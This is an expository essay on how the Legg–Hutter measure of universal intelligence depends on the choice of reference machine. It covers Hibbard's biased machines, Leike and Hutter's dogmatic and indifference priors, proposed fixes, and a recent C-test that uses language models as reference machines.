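# How the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence depends on the choice of reference machine

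## How the measure scores an agent and where the reference machine enters

The Legg–Hutter measure is a mathematical definition of intelligence that gives any agent, whether a program, an animal or a person, a score between 0 and 1. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed psychologists' definitions of human intelligence into one phrase, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula averages the reward an agent can expect across every environment that a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. It measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. That length depends on the computer that runs the program, much as it depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter call this computer the reference machine. There are infinitely many suitable machines,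 and an agent's score varies with the one chosen.

### Agents, environments and value

The measure uses a model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. In each cycle of interaction, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The goal needs no separate description because the environment gives rewards for whatever counts as success in it.

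One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game with two 50-cent coins. Before the coins settle, the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, a guess of 1 wins half the time, while guesses of 0 and 2 each win a quarter of the time. With biased coins, 0 or 2 may be the better guess, and a player who keeps count of the results will eventually notice this.

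A policy π gives the probability of each action, given the whole history so far. An environment μ does the same for the next observation and reward. The policy is the only property of the agent that affects its score. Legg and Hutter accept that an enormous look-up table would therefore score as high as a clever algorithm that behaves in the same way.

The value V(π, μ) is the total reward that policy π can expect in environment μ. This total must be finite to be meaningful. The usual way to ensure this is discounting, which multiplies each reward by a factor γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.95, an agent plans about 20 cycles ahead, and a reward of 0.7 that is 100 cycles away counts for little more than 0.004. Legg and Hutter rejected discounting because someone would have to pick γ, and they wanted a single definition of intelligence, not a different one for each γ. Instead, they admit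 only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The coin game would qualify if, say, a correct guess earned 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on.

### Weights from program lengths

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter set the weights using Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. When asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58.

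Kolmogorov complexity makes "simplest" exact. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine print x. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, since a short loop prints them. A typical random string has no description much shorter than itself. To extend K to environments, Legg and Hutter number all the computable environments in a list and take the complexity of an environment's number. The reference machine has to be a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program of any other computer once it has a suitable translation program. The measure is then

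Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ with total reward of at most 1. V(π, μ) stands for the agent's success in one environment, and the sum for the "wide range". The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is Occam's razor: each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight. An environment of 10 bits can add at most 1/1,024 to anyone's score, and one of 40 bits less than a trillionth. The weights together come to at most 1, because on the type of machine that Legg and Hutter use no valid program is the beginning of another.

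The same sum is also the reward we would expect the agent to earn if we drew an environment at random with these weights and didn't tell the agent which one came up. The weighted average of all environments is the universal mixture, ξ, and Υ(π) equals V(π, ξ), the policy's expected reward in that mixture.

The reference machine appears in the formula only through K. Rewards and values stay the same on every machine, and only the weights move.

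### How far a change of machine can move the weights

The invariance theorem limits how much complexity can change when the reference machine changes. If q is a program that makes one universal machine, U′, imitate another, U, and p is the shortest program for x on U, then q followed by p is a program for x on U′. The complexity of x on U′ therefore exceeds its complexity on U by at most the length of q, whatever x is. The same argument with a program that makes U imitate U′ gives the bound in the other direction. In an example from *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), one constant bounds the difference between complexity in LISP and complexity in Python for every string.

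The proof needs a machine that accepts translated programs without lengthening them, and some universal machines do not. The same notes describe one that the theorem does not cover. It reads its input as a row of ones, a zero and another row of ones, so every program has to be written as a count of ones.

K is an exponent in the formula for Υ, so adding a constant to K multiplies an environment's weight by a factor. Legg and Hutter conclude that K is nearly independent of the machine and that the constant will be small for reasonable machines, but even a 10-bit translation program can change the weight by a factor of up to 1,024. Translators between practical programming languages are far longer. One of only 1,000 bytes has 8,000 bits and could change the weight by a factor of up to 2^8,000, which has more than 2,400 digits.

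A few bits more or less hardly matter for a long, complicated object. But short programs supply most of the sum in Υ, and for them the constant can easily be larger than the complexity. A shift of 2 bits can be enough to change a ranking. Suppose that agent A earns the full reward in one environment and nothing in a second, that agent B does the reverse, and that the two do equally well everywhere else. If the shortest programs for these environments have 3 and 5 bits, A gains 1/8 and B gains 1/32, so A scores higher. On a machine where the lengths are 5 and 3 bits, B scores higher.

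### Why the constant does less harm in prediction

Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction made earlier use of Kolmogorov complexity, and the choice of machine causes much less trouble there. Solomonoff's predictor receives a sequence of zeros and ones, one bit at a time, and predicts the next bit using a universal mixture over possible sources of the sequence. If a K-bit program generates the sequence, the mixture gives the sequence a probability of at least about 2^(−K), however long it grows. A wrong guess means that the predictor gave the true next bit a probability of one half or less, so each wrong guess at least halves the probability of the whole sequence. The predictor can therefore make at most about K wrong guesses.

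Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), states the bound in this form. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* proves a more general theorem that also covers random sources and gives about 1.39 K errors plus a constant in the same case. Switching to a machine with a 10-bit translation program therefore allows about 10 extra mistakes over an infinite sequence under the first bound, or 14 under the second.

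This guarantee concerns the long run. Rathmanner and Hutter concede in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that for a short sequence, one can always find a machine that predicts any chosen continuation. They propose putting existing knowledge, if need be all of science, before the sequence so that it is no longer short. Sterkenburg is less reassured in *Solomonoff induction* (2026). The complexities per symbol on two fixed machines converge as the sequence grows, but for a fixed sequence, the choice of machines can make the difference between the complexities any size. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), Neth grants that predictors based on different machines converge with more data, but points out that the computable approximations anyone could actually run do not always converge.

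Convergence is possible only because the predictor's guesses don't affect the sequence. The next bit arrives regardless of the guess and corrects a bad starting assumption. An agent that acts isn't guaranteed such corrections. If its initial weights make a harmless action look disastrous, the agent will avoid it and never receive the evidence that the action is harmless.

### AIXI and the ordering of simpler agents

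AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, extends Solomonoff's predictor to an agent that acts. At each step, it calculates the probability of every environment from the history so far and the initial weights 2^(−K(μ)). It then considers all possible futures under each of its possible actions and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K. AIXI is defined as the policy that maximises reward in the universal mixture, and Υ(π) is the reward in that mixture, so AIXI has the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI.

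AIXI scores highest only if it uses the same reference machine as the measure. AIXI's definition includes a reference machine, and whoever computes Υ chooses one separately. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that if the two machines differ, AIXI's score can fall almost to the minimum.

To show that the measure agrees with intuition further down the scale, Legg and Hutter compare some much simpler agents:

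- An agent that acts at random comes near the bottom, since it exploits no regularity, however plain.
- Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does superbly in one environment, but that environment is complex and so has a small weight. Its total is very low.
- A table-building agent records which rewards followed which action after each observation. It takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. It should beat both the random agent and Deep Blue.
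- An agent with two steps of memory keeps the same kind of table for the last two cycles. It can master an environment that pays only when the action differs from the previous one, which the first table cannot represent.
- A forward-looking agent maximises the sum of the next two rewards. In one environment it can rest at the foot of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for nothing and slide down for a larger one. Climbing and sliding pay more than five times as much as resting twice, but an agent that looks only one step ahead will usually rest.

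Most people would expect this ordering, but the argument for it is informal, and nobody computed a sum. If one agent did at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, it would score higher on every machine, because all the weights are positive. But Legg and Hutter claim an advantage only "in general" or in almost all environments. A longer memory also means the table has more entries to fill, which slows learning where the last observation would have been enough. Whether the gains outweigh the losses depends on the weights. Deep Blue's low score depends on them even more directly, because it requires chess to take a long program. On a machine with the rules of chess built in, a program for chess could be a few bits long.

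### What Legg and Hutter claimed about objectivity

Legg and Hutter list "Objective" among the measure's properties, writing that it "does not depend on any subjective criteria". When they compare it with other tests of machine intelligence, they call a test objective if it does not rely on assessments such as the opinions of human judges. The Turing test is not objective in this sense, because it relies on judges who try to tell a computer from a person. Υ is objective because its score follows from mathematics alone once the reference machine is fixed.

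Legg and Hutter discussed the choice of machine under the heading "Unbiased". They argued that weights based on computation favour no culture or species, since all the models of computation proposed so far can compute the same things. They conceded that this did not entirely remove the problem of bias, and that "the relative intelligence of agents can change if we change our reference machine". They suggested limiting the machine's complexity, for instance the number of its internal states and tape symbols. Among simple machines, they expected the choice to have only a minor effect on the scores of highly intelligent agents, and they thought the ordering of the simple agents above was not particularly sensitive to it either. They proved neither expectation, and they noted that no one had yet found an elegant way to identify a uniquely simplest machine.

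So the claim is consistent with the concession, but it is narrower than it sounds. The measure uses no human judges, but someone still has to choose the reference machine. In the same comparison, Legg and Hutter rate their measure as fully defined, although the formula has no value until someone makes that choice. The reference machine is also a free parameter by the standard they had applied to the discount factor.

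### The version of the measure in the 2015 results

Leike and Hutter proved their theorems for a slightly different version of Υ. The 2007 definition covers environments whose probabilities a program can compute. The 2015 version adds those whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below, including environments that may stop responding. It also allows any universal prior, meaning any positive weights that sum to at most 1. If a program can approximate the weights from below too, the universal mixture ξ is itself in the class. Blending ξ with any other environment in the class, in almost any proportion, then gives another universal mixture. This step fails for the 2007 class because a mixture of all computable environments is not itself computable.

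Second, Leike and Hutter bring back discounting. They replace the limit on total reward with a fixed schedule of discounts whose sum is finite, so the rewards after some step hardly count in any environment. For any desired accuracy, a finite number of initial actions, perhaps a thousand or a million, is then enough to determine an agent's score. Under the 2007 rule, no single cutoff works for all environments, because an environment may give all its reward arbitrarily late.

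## How changing the machine reverses the ranking of agents

Legg and Hutter conceded that rankings can change with the reference machine, but they gave no example. Bill Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009) showed how to take any computable environment and build a machine on which that environment determines almost the whole score. The journal version, *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2011), repeated the conclusion that the measure is biased unless the choice of universal machine is restricted in some way.

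### Hibbard's machine

Take any reference machine U₀, an environment μ to favour and a whole number n. The new machine treats a program according to how it begins:

- The program "1" runs μ.
- A program that begins with between 1 and n zeros, followed by a one, never halts.
- A program that begins with n + 1 zeros runs whatever comes after them on U₀.

The new machine is still universal, since it can run everything that U₀ can. But μ now has a one-bit program and therefore a weight of 1/2, while the shortest program for every other environment is n + 1 bits longer than before. With n = 10, this divides the other weights by 2,048. Those weights summed to at most 1 on the old machine, so they now sum to less than 0.0005. An agent's score is therefore half its value in μ, plus less than 0.0005 from all other environments.

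Suppose that μ is chess, with a reward for winning. If Deep Blue wins nearly every game, it scores almost 0.5, about as high as any agent can score on this machine. The table-building agent, which Legg and Hutter ranked above Deep Blue, loses nearly every game and scores close to 0, so the ranking reverses without any change to either program.

### Blending in a single environment

Leike and Hutter use a more general tool, the mixing lemma. Let ξ be a universal mixture whose weights a program can approximate from below, let ρ be any environment in the class, and let q and q′ be fractions with q above 0 and q + q′ at most 1. Then

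ξ′ = qξ + q′ρ

is also a universal mixture. To prove this, multiply every old weight by q and then add q′ to the weight of ρ. All the weights are still positive, and they still sum to at most 1. A prior needs no other property to count as universal, so a single environment can have 99.9% of the weight.

A machine can produce such a blend if ρ has enough short programs. Leike and Hutter allow a second way of getting weights from a machine, in which an environment's weight is the probability that the machine runs it when fed random bits. All of the environment's programs then count, not only the shortest. We can build a new machine that runs the old one if its input begins with ten zeros, and runs ρ on any other input. Ten random bits are all zeros with probability 1/1,024, so the old mixture keeps about 0.001 of the weight and ρ gets about 0.999. Under the 2007 formula, which counts only the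 shortest program, one environment can't have a weight above 1/2.

Suppose that agents A and B score 0.6 and 0.4 on the old machine and that their first actions differ. Let ρ pay a reward of 1 forever if the first action is B's, and 0 forever if it is A's. The discounts are scaled so that a reward of 1 forever has a value of 1. With weights of 0.001 and 0.999, the new scores are:

- A: 0.001 × 0.6 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.0006
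- B: 0.001 × 0.4 + 0.999 × 1 = 0.9994

Leike and Hutter describe a reference machine on which no deterministic policy scores between 0.001 and 0.999, because the first action determines nearly all of the score.

A reversal needs far less than this. A leads by 0.2 and ρ favours B by 1, so B overtakes A once the weight of ρ in the blend exceeds 1/6. Hibbard's machine with n = 0 is enough. On that machine, the program "1" runs ρ, and a "0" followed by any old program runs that program, so every other environment becomes just one bit more complex. A's score drops to 0.3, and B scores at least 0.5.

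The invariance theorem permits this reversal because it only limits the factor by which each weight can change. If the shortest program for ρ had 30 bits on the old machine, ρ's weight has risen by a factor of 2^29, while the other weights have halved. The theorem's constant is large enough to cover the rise, since any program that makes the old machine imitate the new one has to include a description of ρ. Two agents would keep their order if every weight changed by the same factor, but the theorem allows the factors to differ. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) similarly argues that Solomonoff's bounds on prediction error are compatible with arbitrarily poor decisions, because the bounds, though finite, can be arbitrarily large for any particular sequence.

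### The dogmatic prior

In the examples so far, the new machine changes the grading and leaves the agents alone. AIXI also plans with weights from a reference machine, so a bad machine can ruin its behaviour too. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow any chosen computable policy π, provided that π can expect more than some tiny amount of reward. The construction has four steps, shown here with the tiny amount, ε, set to 0.01:

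1. Define an environment ν that copies ξ for as long as the agent does what π would do. It gives the same observations and rewards with the same probabilities. After the first deviation from π, it pays 0 forever. Since π is computable and ξ is in the class, ν is in the class as well.
2. Blend the two, with weight 0.99 on ν and 0.01 on ξ. By the mixing lemma, the result is a universal mixture. Build AIXI on it.
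3. Let AIXI follow π for a while. Whatever it observes was equally probable under ν and under ξ, so the observations are no evidence for either. The odds are still 99 to 1 after a million steps.
4. Compare AIXI's options at any later step. A deviation has a 99% chance of ending all reward, so it is worth at most 0.01 even if ξ would pay the maximum from then on. Following π is worth whatever ξ predicts for π, because ν and ξ agree about that. If this is more than 0.01, the action π would take is the only optimal one.

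The copying in the first step is essential. In *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter criticised a simpler example in which the bad environment gives a fixed, tiny reward for obedience. AIXI would soon receive different rewards and drop the hypothesis. The commenter instead proposed an AIXI that keeps printing "I am stupid" because it is almost certain that printing anything else would end all reward. Withholding reward for long enough should make it try something else, since it would then expect little reward from obeying. But if ε is small enough, an occasional accidental reward could keep it obedient.

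Such an agent can still predict well. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value. But it never tests its beliefs about the actions it avoids. In one of their examples, the task is to predict bits, and π gets every third bit right. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for π also gets only a third right, although random guessing would get half. In a choice between slot machines, it can stay forever with any machine that pays something.

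### Bad agents and bad tests

To turn this into a result about scores, Leike and Hutter choose a step k after which the discounted rewards add almost nothing to the total. There are only finitely many histories of up to k steps, and after each of them π's expected reward under ξ is positive. They can therefore set ε below the smallest of these expected rewards, which makes AIXI follow π for all k steps. So for any computable policy, there is a machine on which AIXI earns almost exactly what that policy earns in every environment.

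An AIXI built on a suitably chosen machine can have nearly the lowest possible score on a given measure. The policy with the lowest score is the one that minimises expected reward, which Leike and Hutter call "AIXI's twin sister". No program can compute this policy, but a table of its first k actions is computable and, for large enough k, scores almost as badly. An AIXI that is dogmatic about following such a table can therefore score within any chosen margin of the minimum. This low score reflects the agent's actual behaviour, since it acts as the table dictates. The same agent still has the highest possible score when measured on its own machine.

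It is even easier to leave AIXI unchanged and change the measure. The reference machine can assign weight 1 − ε to an environment that gives reward 0 forever if the agent's first action is the same as AIXI's, and reward 1 forever otherwise. AIXI then scores at most ε, although its abilities are unchanged, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 1 − ε. Hibbard (2008) anticipated this result in an extended version of the 2009 paper. For any number of steps n, some environment gives AIXI no reward during the first n steps and gives another agent full reward throughout them. If most of the reward weight falls in those steps, the other agent can score higher than AIXI under a machine that gives this environment a high weight.

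The choice of machine can also favor a bad agent. Leike and Hutter prove that any computable policy, even "do nothing", scores within ε of the maximum on some machine. Their proof uses the dogmatic prior again: the top-scoring AIXI on that machine behaves almost exactly like the policy, so the policy scores almost as high. The maximum may be low, however. If doing nothing earns 0.1 under ξ, the best score under the dogmatic prior is barely above 0.1.

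A score within ε of the maximum is also weak evidence of intelligence on its own, because every agent gets one if nearly all the weight is on an environment that gives reward 1 whatever the agent does. The mixing lemma allows a more damaging case, in which an environment with weight 1 − ε gives reward 1 for as long as the agent does nothing and 0 forever once it acts. The idle agent then scores at least 1 − ε, and an agent that acts at the first step scores at most ε.

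An agent with a dogmatic prior would do better with a different prior. A rigged measure is a separate problem, because improving an agent's general abilities may not raise its score.

### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter also describe a machine that gives all agents the same score if their lifetime is finite, meaning that rewards after some step m don't count. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The machine treats the first m bits of each program as a mask. If the mask has a 1 at a given step, the machine flips the agent's action at that step before passing it to the rest of the program. Since all masks have the same weight, either action arrives as a 0 half the time and as a 1 half the time. The agent's choices therefore have no effect on its expected rewards during its lifetime.

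The result fails if the lifetime increases while the machine stays the same, because actions after step m reach the environment unchanged. Leike and Hutter call the machine unnatural, since it has no programs of m bits or fewer. The proof also adds up the weights of all programs, whereas the 2007 formula counts each environment once, however many programs produce it. Hibbard had already seen that a measure that sums over programs would make it possible to equalise agents.

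### Which proofs apply to the 2007 definition

The mixing step also works under the 2007 definition if the added environment is computable and keeps its total reward within the limit. A reward of 1 forever would exceed the limit, so the environment can instead give 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on. With that change, the reversal of A and B, the rigged test for AIXI and the direct argument for the idle agent all hold for suitable positive weights. With weights of exactly 2^(−K), Hibbard's machine can still bring AIXI's score as close to 0 as desired, but AIXI's rival scores about 1/2 instead of nearly 1.

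The dogmatic prior needs a different proof, because ν copies ξ, and ξ is not in the 2007 class. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives one that pairs each environment with a twin. The twin behaves identically until the agent deviates from π, then gives 0 reward forever. The prior moves nearly all of each environment's weight to its twin. Leike wrote the proof for the larger class, but it also works for the 2007 class, since the twin of a computable environment is computable and never gives more reward than the original.

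The proof that some AIXI agents score near the minimum doesn't carry over directly, because it relies on there being a time step after which rewards add almost nothing to the score. The indifference prior doesn't carry over directly either, because it requires a finite lifetime.

### Any two policies can change places

Leike and Hutter proved that when the class contains all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy beats it in one environment without losing to it in another. So no agent can guarantee that it outranks a rival on every reference machine by doing at least as well in every environment.

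Suppose policy P seems to be at least as good as policy Q everywhere and better somewhere. After some history that both can reach, the two policies must choose different actions, because otherwise they would receive the same rewards in every environment. Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" for Q. It replays the observations and rewards of that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is Q's and 0 forever otherwise, so Q does better there than P. The buddy environment is computable even if the policies are not, because it only has to store a finite history and one action.

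The paper stops at this point, but a stronger result follows from its proofs in a few lines. Take any two deterministic policies whose values differ in at least one environment. Each has a buddy environment in which it beats the other. Let D be P's lead over Q on the current machine, and let g be Q's lead in its own buddy environment. If we blend in that environment with weight q, Q overtakes P when

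q · g > (1 − q) · D.

A weight close enough to 1 on the other agent's buddy environment always puts that agent ahead of P. The same argument with P's buddy environment puts P ahead, so a suitable prior can rank the two either way.

With discounting, giving the buddy environment a weight of one half is always enough to reverse the ranking. Suppose this environment separates the two policies at the earliest step where they can differ. They earn the same reward before that step, so their values in any environment can differ by at most the share of discounted reward that remains. In the buddy environment they differ by exactly that share, so g is larger than D. A machine with a one-bit program for the buddy environment, and programs one bit longer than before for everything else, can therefore reverse the ranking of any such pair. In the 2007 class, the buddy environment can give only the reward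 that the limit leaves after the replayed history, so reversing the ranking may require lengthening the other programs by more than one bit.

This applies to two policies at a time and does not mean that a machine can put any list of agents in any order. Leike's thesis extends the Pareto result to policies that choose at random, so it also covers the simple agents that Legg and Hutter ranked. Suppose an environment has two actions and gives a reward of 0.01 for the first action, whichever it is, and 0.99 at the second step if the agent switches to the other. After the first step, the table-building agent has recorded a reward for the action it took and has no record for the other, so it repeats the first action 95% of the time. Its expected total reward is about 0.06. The random agent switches half the time, so its expected total is about 0.5. If this environment is the favourite on Hibbard's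 machine with n = 10, the random agent scores about 0.25 and the table-building agent about 0.03.

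## Attempts to fix the machine or do without one

The machines that reverse rankings all have something peculiar built in, such as the rules of chess or a penalty for departing from one policy. Some researchers have looked for a principle that excludes such machines. Others average over all machines, pick one by convention, or change the measure so that the choice matters less.

### Searching for a natural machine

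Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the number of internal states and tape symbols the machine can have. Only finitely many Turing machines fit within such a limit, so a tight limit excludes any machine with a complicated environment like chess built in. Several small machines would remain, and some of them could still favour a simple environment. It is also unclear which small machine is simplest, because a designer can save states by adding symbols. A programming language would work equally well as the reference machine, but it has no states to count.

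Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) describe a more general difficulty in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. For any probability distribution, someone can design a language in which the most probable strings have the shortest descriptions. Every set of weights is therefore a preference for simplicity in some language, so asking for "simple" environments excludes nothing until someone chooses the language.

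In 2010 Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily other machines can imitate them, so that nobody would have to choose one. Suppose we feed random bits to a universal machine until they form a program that makes it imitate another machine. We then move to that machine and repeat. A machine that is easy to imitate needs only a short program, which random bits are more likely to form, so the process should spend most of its time on such machines and little on one with chess built in.

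This works with only two machines. If U needs 2 bits to imitate V, and V needs 4 bits to imitate U, the process moves from U to V with probability 1/4 and back with probability 1/16. In the long run it spends 80% of its time on V and 20% on U, wherever it starts. These shares are called a stationary distribution, and they would have given Müller weights that don't depend on an initial choice. But Leike and Hutter report that no stationary distribution exists for the infinite collection of all universal machines. Since every universal machine can imitate every other, this means the share of time spent on any particular machine shrinks towards zero.

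### Requiring short translation programs

Leike and Hutter consider a more modest requirement. Start from a reasonable machine U and accept another machine only if the translation programs between the two are short in both directions. They calculated upper bounds on these lengths for their own bad machines:

| Bad machine | Extra bits to run it on U | Extra bits to run U on it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior, lifetime of m steps | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
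| Dogmatic prior, policy π, threshold ε | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

K(U) is the length of the shortest program that makes U imitate itself. The indifference prior has a short description, but with a lifetime of 1,000 steps, its machine needs up to 1,000 extra bits to run U. Limiting those extra bits to 100 would exclude this machine.

The dogmatic prior is harder to exclude. With ε = 0.001, its machine needs only about 10 extra bits to run U. The number of extra bits U needs to run that machine grows with the complexity of the favoured policy. A limit on these extra bits could exclude a machine that is dogmatic about playing like Deep Blue, which takes a very long program, but would probably allow one that is dogmatic about doing nothing, which takes a very short program.

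Even a strict limit on translation length guarantees few rankings. If both translation programs have at most c bits, each environment's weight can rise or fall by a factor of at most 2^c, and so can each agent's score. Agent A is then certain to stay ahead of agent B only if its score is more than 4^c times as high. For c = 10, the required ratio is about a million. For c = 1 it is 4, so a lead of 0.6 to 0.4 is still not guaranteed to hold.

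The requirement also needs a starting machine to measure closeness from, and Leike and Hutter conclude that it only moves the choice to that machine. If a dogmatic machine is close to U, then U is also close to it. Someone who started from the dogmatic machine would accept that machine, since it would need no translation program.

### Averaging over all machines

If no machine is special, one could average over all of them. For sequence prediction, *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* gives every universal machine a positive weight and predicts with the weighted average of their priors. It proves that the possible averages are exactly the priors that single machines already produce.

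Half of the proof is easy. An average of universal mixtures still gives every source of sequences a positive weight, so it is a universal mixture too. For the other half, take any universal mixture ξ and any average c over all machines. Because ξ is universal, it already gives c some weight, say 0.002. Remove 0.001 of that weight and scale up what is left, so that

ξ′ = (ξ − 0.001 c) / 0.999.

The mixture ξ′ is still universal, so some machine produces it. A new average that gives weight 0.001 to c and 0.999 to that machine's mixture is 0.999 ξ′ + 0.001 c, which equals ξ.

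So any universal prior is an average over all machines for some choice of weights. The argument only redistributes weights, so it should also apply to the 2015 class of environments, where the dogmatic prior would be such an average too. Averaging therefore excludes no universal prior unless someone also restricts the weights on the machines. The paper acknowledges that its method depends on those weights just as Solomonoff's depends on the choice of machine.

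Averaging has one advantage in prediction, because the weights on the machines can change with the data. If the machine that generates a collection of sequences starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the average loses less than 10 bits of accuracy in total compared with that machine, however many sequences there are. But this learning would not correct a dogmatic agent, because nothing the agent observes while it obeys the dogmatic prior is evidence against that prior.

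### Agreeing on a machine

People could agree on a reference machine by convention, without proving that it is special. Ebtekar and colleagues propose a "Schelling point", an option that people converge on because it stands out. Everyone would use the same minimal machine and put their own knowledge in a separate store, called an oracle, that programs can read. People who prefer different programming languages would keep interpreters for them in the oracle, and a program could call an interpreter with a short pointer. In one of their examples, a reader who knows where to find *Hamlet* can specify the whole play with the words "Text of Hamlet".

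If people also know of machines V and W, interpreters for those machines can go into the oracle too. The shared machine then predicts as well as V or W, apart from a fixed penalty for the pointer and the routine that follows it. The paper concludes that the exact choice of shared machine "matters little" if these penalties are small.

The proof is for logarithmic loss, under which a predictor that gave the true next bit a probability of 1/8 loses 3 bits. Another predictor can do substantially better than the shared machine only if its code contains information about the data that the oracle lacks. A 10-bit pointer therefore adds about 10 bits of loss over the entire sequence, far less than the harm that 10 bits can do in Υ.

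Ebtekar and colleagues also show that the guarantee fails when a predictor has to commit to a guess and loses a point for each mistake. For any method of guessing, some sequence makes every guess wrong, even though always guessing 0 or always guessing 1 would be right at least half the time. Similarly, an agent in the Legg–Hutter setting has to commit to an action at every step.

The convention also leaves open what the oracle should contain when the aim is to score agents. If the oracle holds a copy of the web, a short program can fetch the rules of chess, and Legg and Hutter's reason for giving Deep Blue a very low score no longer applies. Two examiners who use the same machine but different oracles could rank the same agents differently.

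### Fixing a machine and testing agents

Someone who wants to run a test can pick a reference machine. Legg and Joel Veness did this in 2011 with the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, a practical approximation of Υ that tests agents on randomly generated programs for one machine. Picking a machine makes the scores definite, but it doesn't show whether another machine would have ranked the agents in the same order.

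Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, compared several reference machines directly, using a different kind of test. In his original C-test, from 1998, the task was to give the next letter in sequences generated by programs for a very simple computer. The new version uses large language models as reference machines, with prompts as their programs. One sequence is Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro. A program to continue it on a bare Turing machine would be long because it would have to contain the geography. For a language model, the prompt "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" is enough.

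The test measures the difficulty of a sequence in bits, as the lowest total found for any prompt that leads the reference model to the right continuation. Each word of the prompt adds more bits the lower the probability the reference model assigns it, so a word with a probability of 1/8 adds 3 bits. The test then adds the logarithm of the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes to reach the answer. If the model can continue the sequence without a prompt, only this logarithm counts.

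Hernández-Orallo chose three reference models that fit on a modest graphics processor and have accessible word probabilities: Qwen3-14B, the smaller Qwen3-8B, and Phi-4-reasoning. From a pool of 151 sequences, Qwen3-14B yielded 51 usable items, Qwen3-8B yielded 32, and Phi-4-reasoning yielded 38. Hernández-Orallo then tested twelve other models, measuring each model's ability as the difficulty at which its success rate falls to one half.

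The three reference models ranked the examinees in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99, where 1 means identical rankings. The scale changed more than the order. Abilities measured with Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times as high as those measured with Qwen3-14B, because Qwen3-8B is the weaker model and needs more bits to describe the same sequences.

The order was less certain among the strongest examinees. With Qwen3-14B as the reference, GPT-5.6-sol kept a success rate of at least two thirds up to 129 bits, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so up to 116. With Phi-4-reasoning as the reference, Fable reached 130 bits and GPT-5.6-sol reached 125. These differences are small for tests of 51 and 38 items, and another model answered some requests that Fable refused.

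The reference models also had an advantage on their own scales, because a sequence enters a model's test only if that model can continue it with some prompt. To look for a further bias, Hernández-Orallo gave Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning the 28 sequences that both had accepted. Each model's own difficulty scale predicted its successes and failures better than the other's did, by 0.18 in correlation for Qwen and 0.07 for Phi. For the twelve other models, the average difference was 0.02.

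The stable ranking is encouraging for tests of this kind, but it is weak evidence about Υ. All three reference models learned from human text, two belong to the same family, and nobody designed any of them to favour an examinee. The C-test also measures difficulty directly in bits, so an error of one bit matters much less than it does in Υ. The examinees only continue sequences, so a wrong answer never prevents them from seeing later evidence.

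### Giving a random agent a neutral score

Another approach keeps the formula for Υ but requires the machine to be symmetric between rewards and punishments. In this version, rewards run from −1 to 1, and every environment has a mirror image that gives the same observations with the sign of each reward reversed. A machine is symmetric if the shortest programs for an environment and its mirror image always have the same length. Alexander and Hutter proved that such machines exist by giving a mechanical procedure for making any machine symmetric, and Alexander and Pedersen build on this proof in *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*.

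On a symmetric machine, an agent that ignores its rewards, such as the random agent, scores exactly 0. It behaves the same way in an environment and in its mirror image, and the two have equal weight, so its scores in them cancel. Leike and Hutter mention the equivalent choice for rewards between 0 and 1, which gives the random agent a score of 1/2.

Symmetry also excludes reference machines under which an agent that does nothing scores near the top. Such an agent ignores its rewards, so it scores 0 under a symmetric machine, however much weight the machine gives to an environment that rewards idleness.

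But the ranking of agents that respond to rewards can still reverse. Suppose a sensible agent repeats an action after a reward and switches after a punishment, while a contrary agent does the opposite. The environment from the end of the previous section gives 0.01 for the first action and another 0.99 for then switching to the other one, so the sensible agent earns 0.01 and the contrary agent earns 1. If the signs of the rewards are reversed, the first action gives −0.01 and switching gives another −0.99, so the sensible agent gets −1 and the contrary agent gets −0.01.

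Now build a machine on which the program "10" runs this environment and "11" runs its mirror image. Any other program has to start with eleven zeros, followed by a program for an existing symmetric machine. The new machine is symmetric too, and each of the two favoured environments has a weight of 1/4. To within 0.0005, the scores are:

- Sensible agent: (0.01 − 1) / 4 = −0.2475
- Contrary agent: (1 − 0.01) / 4 = 0.2475

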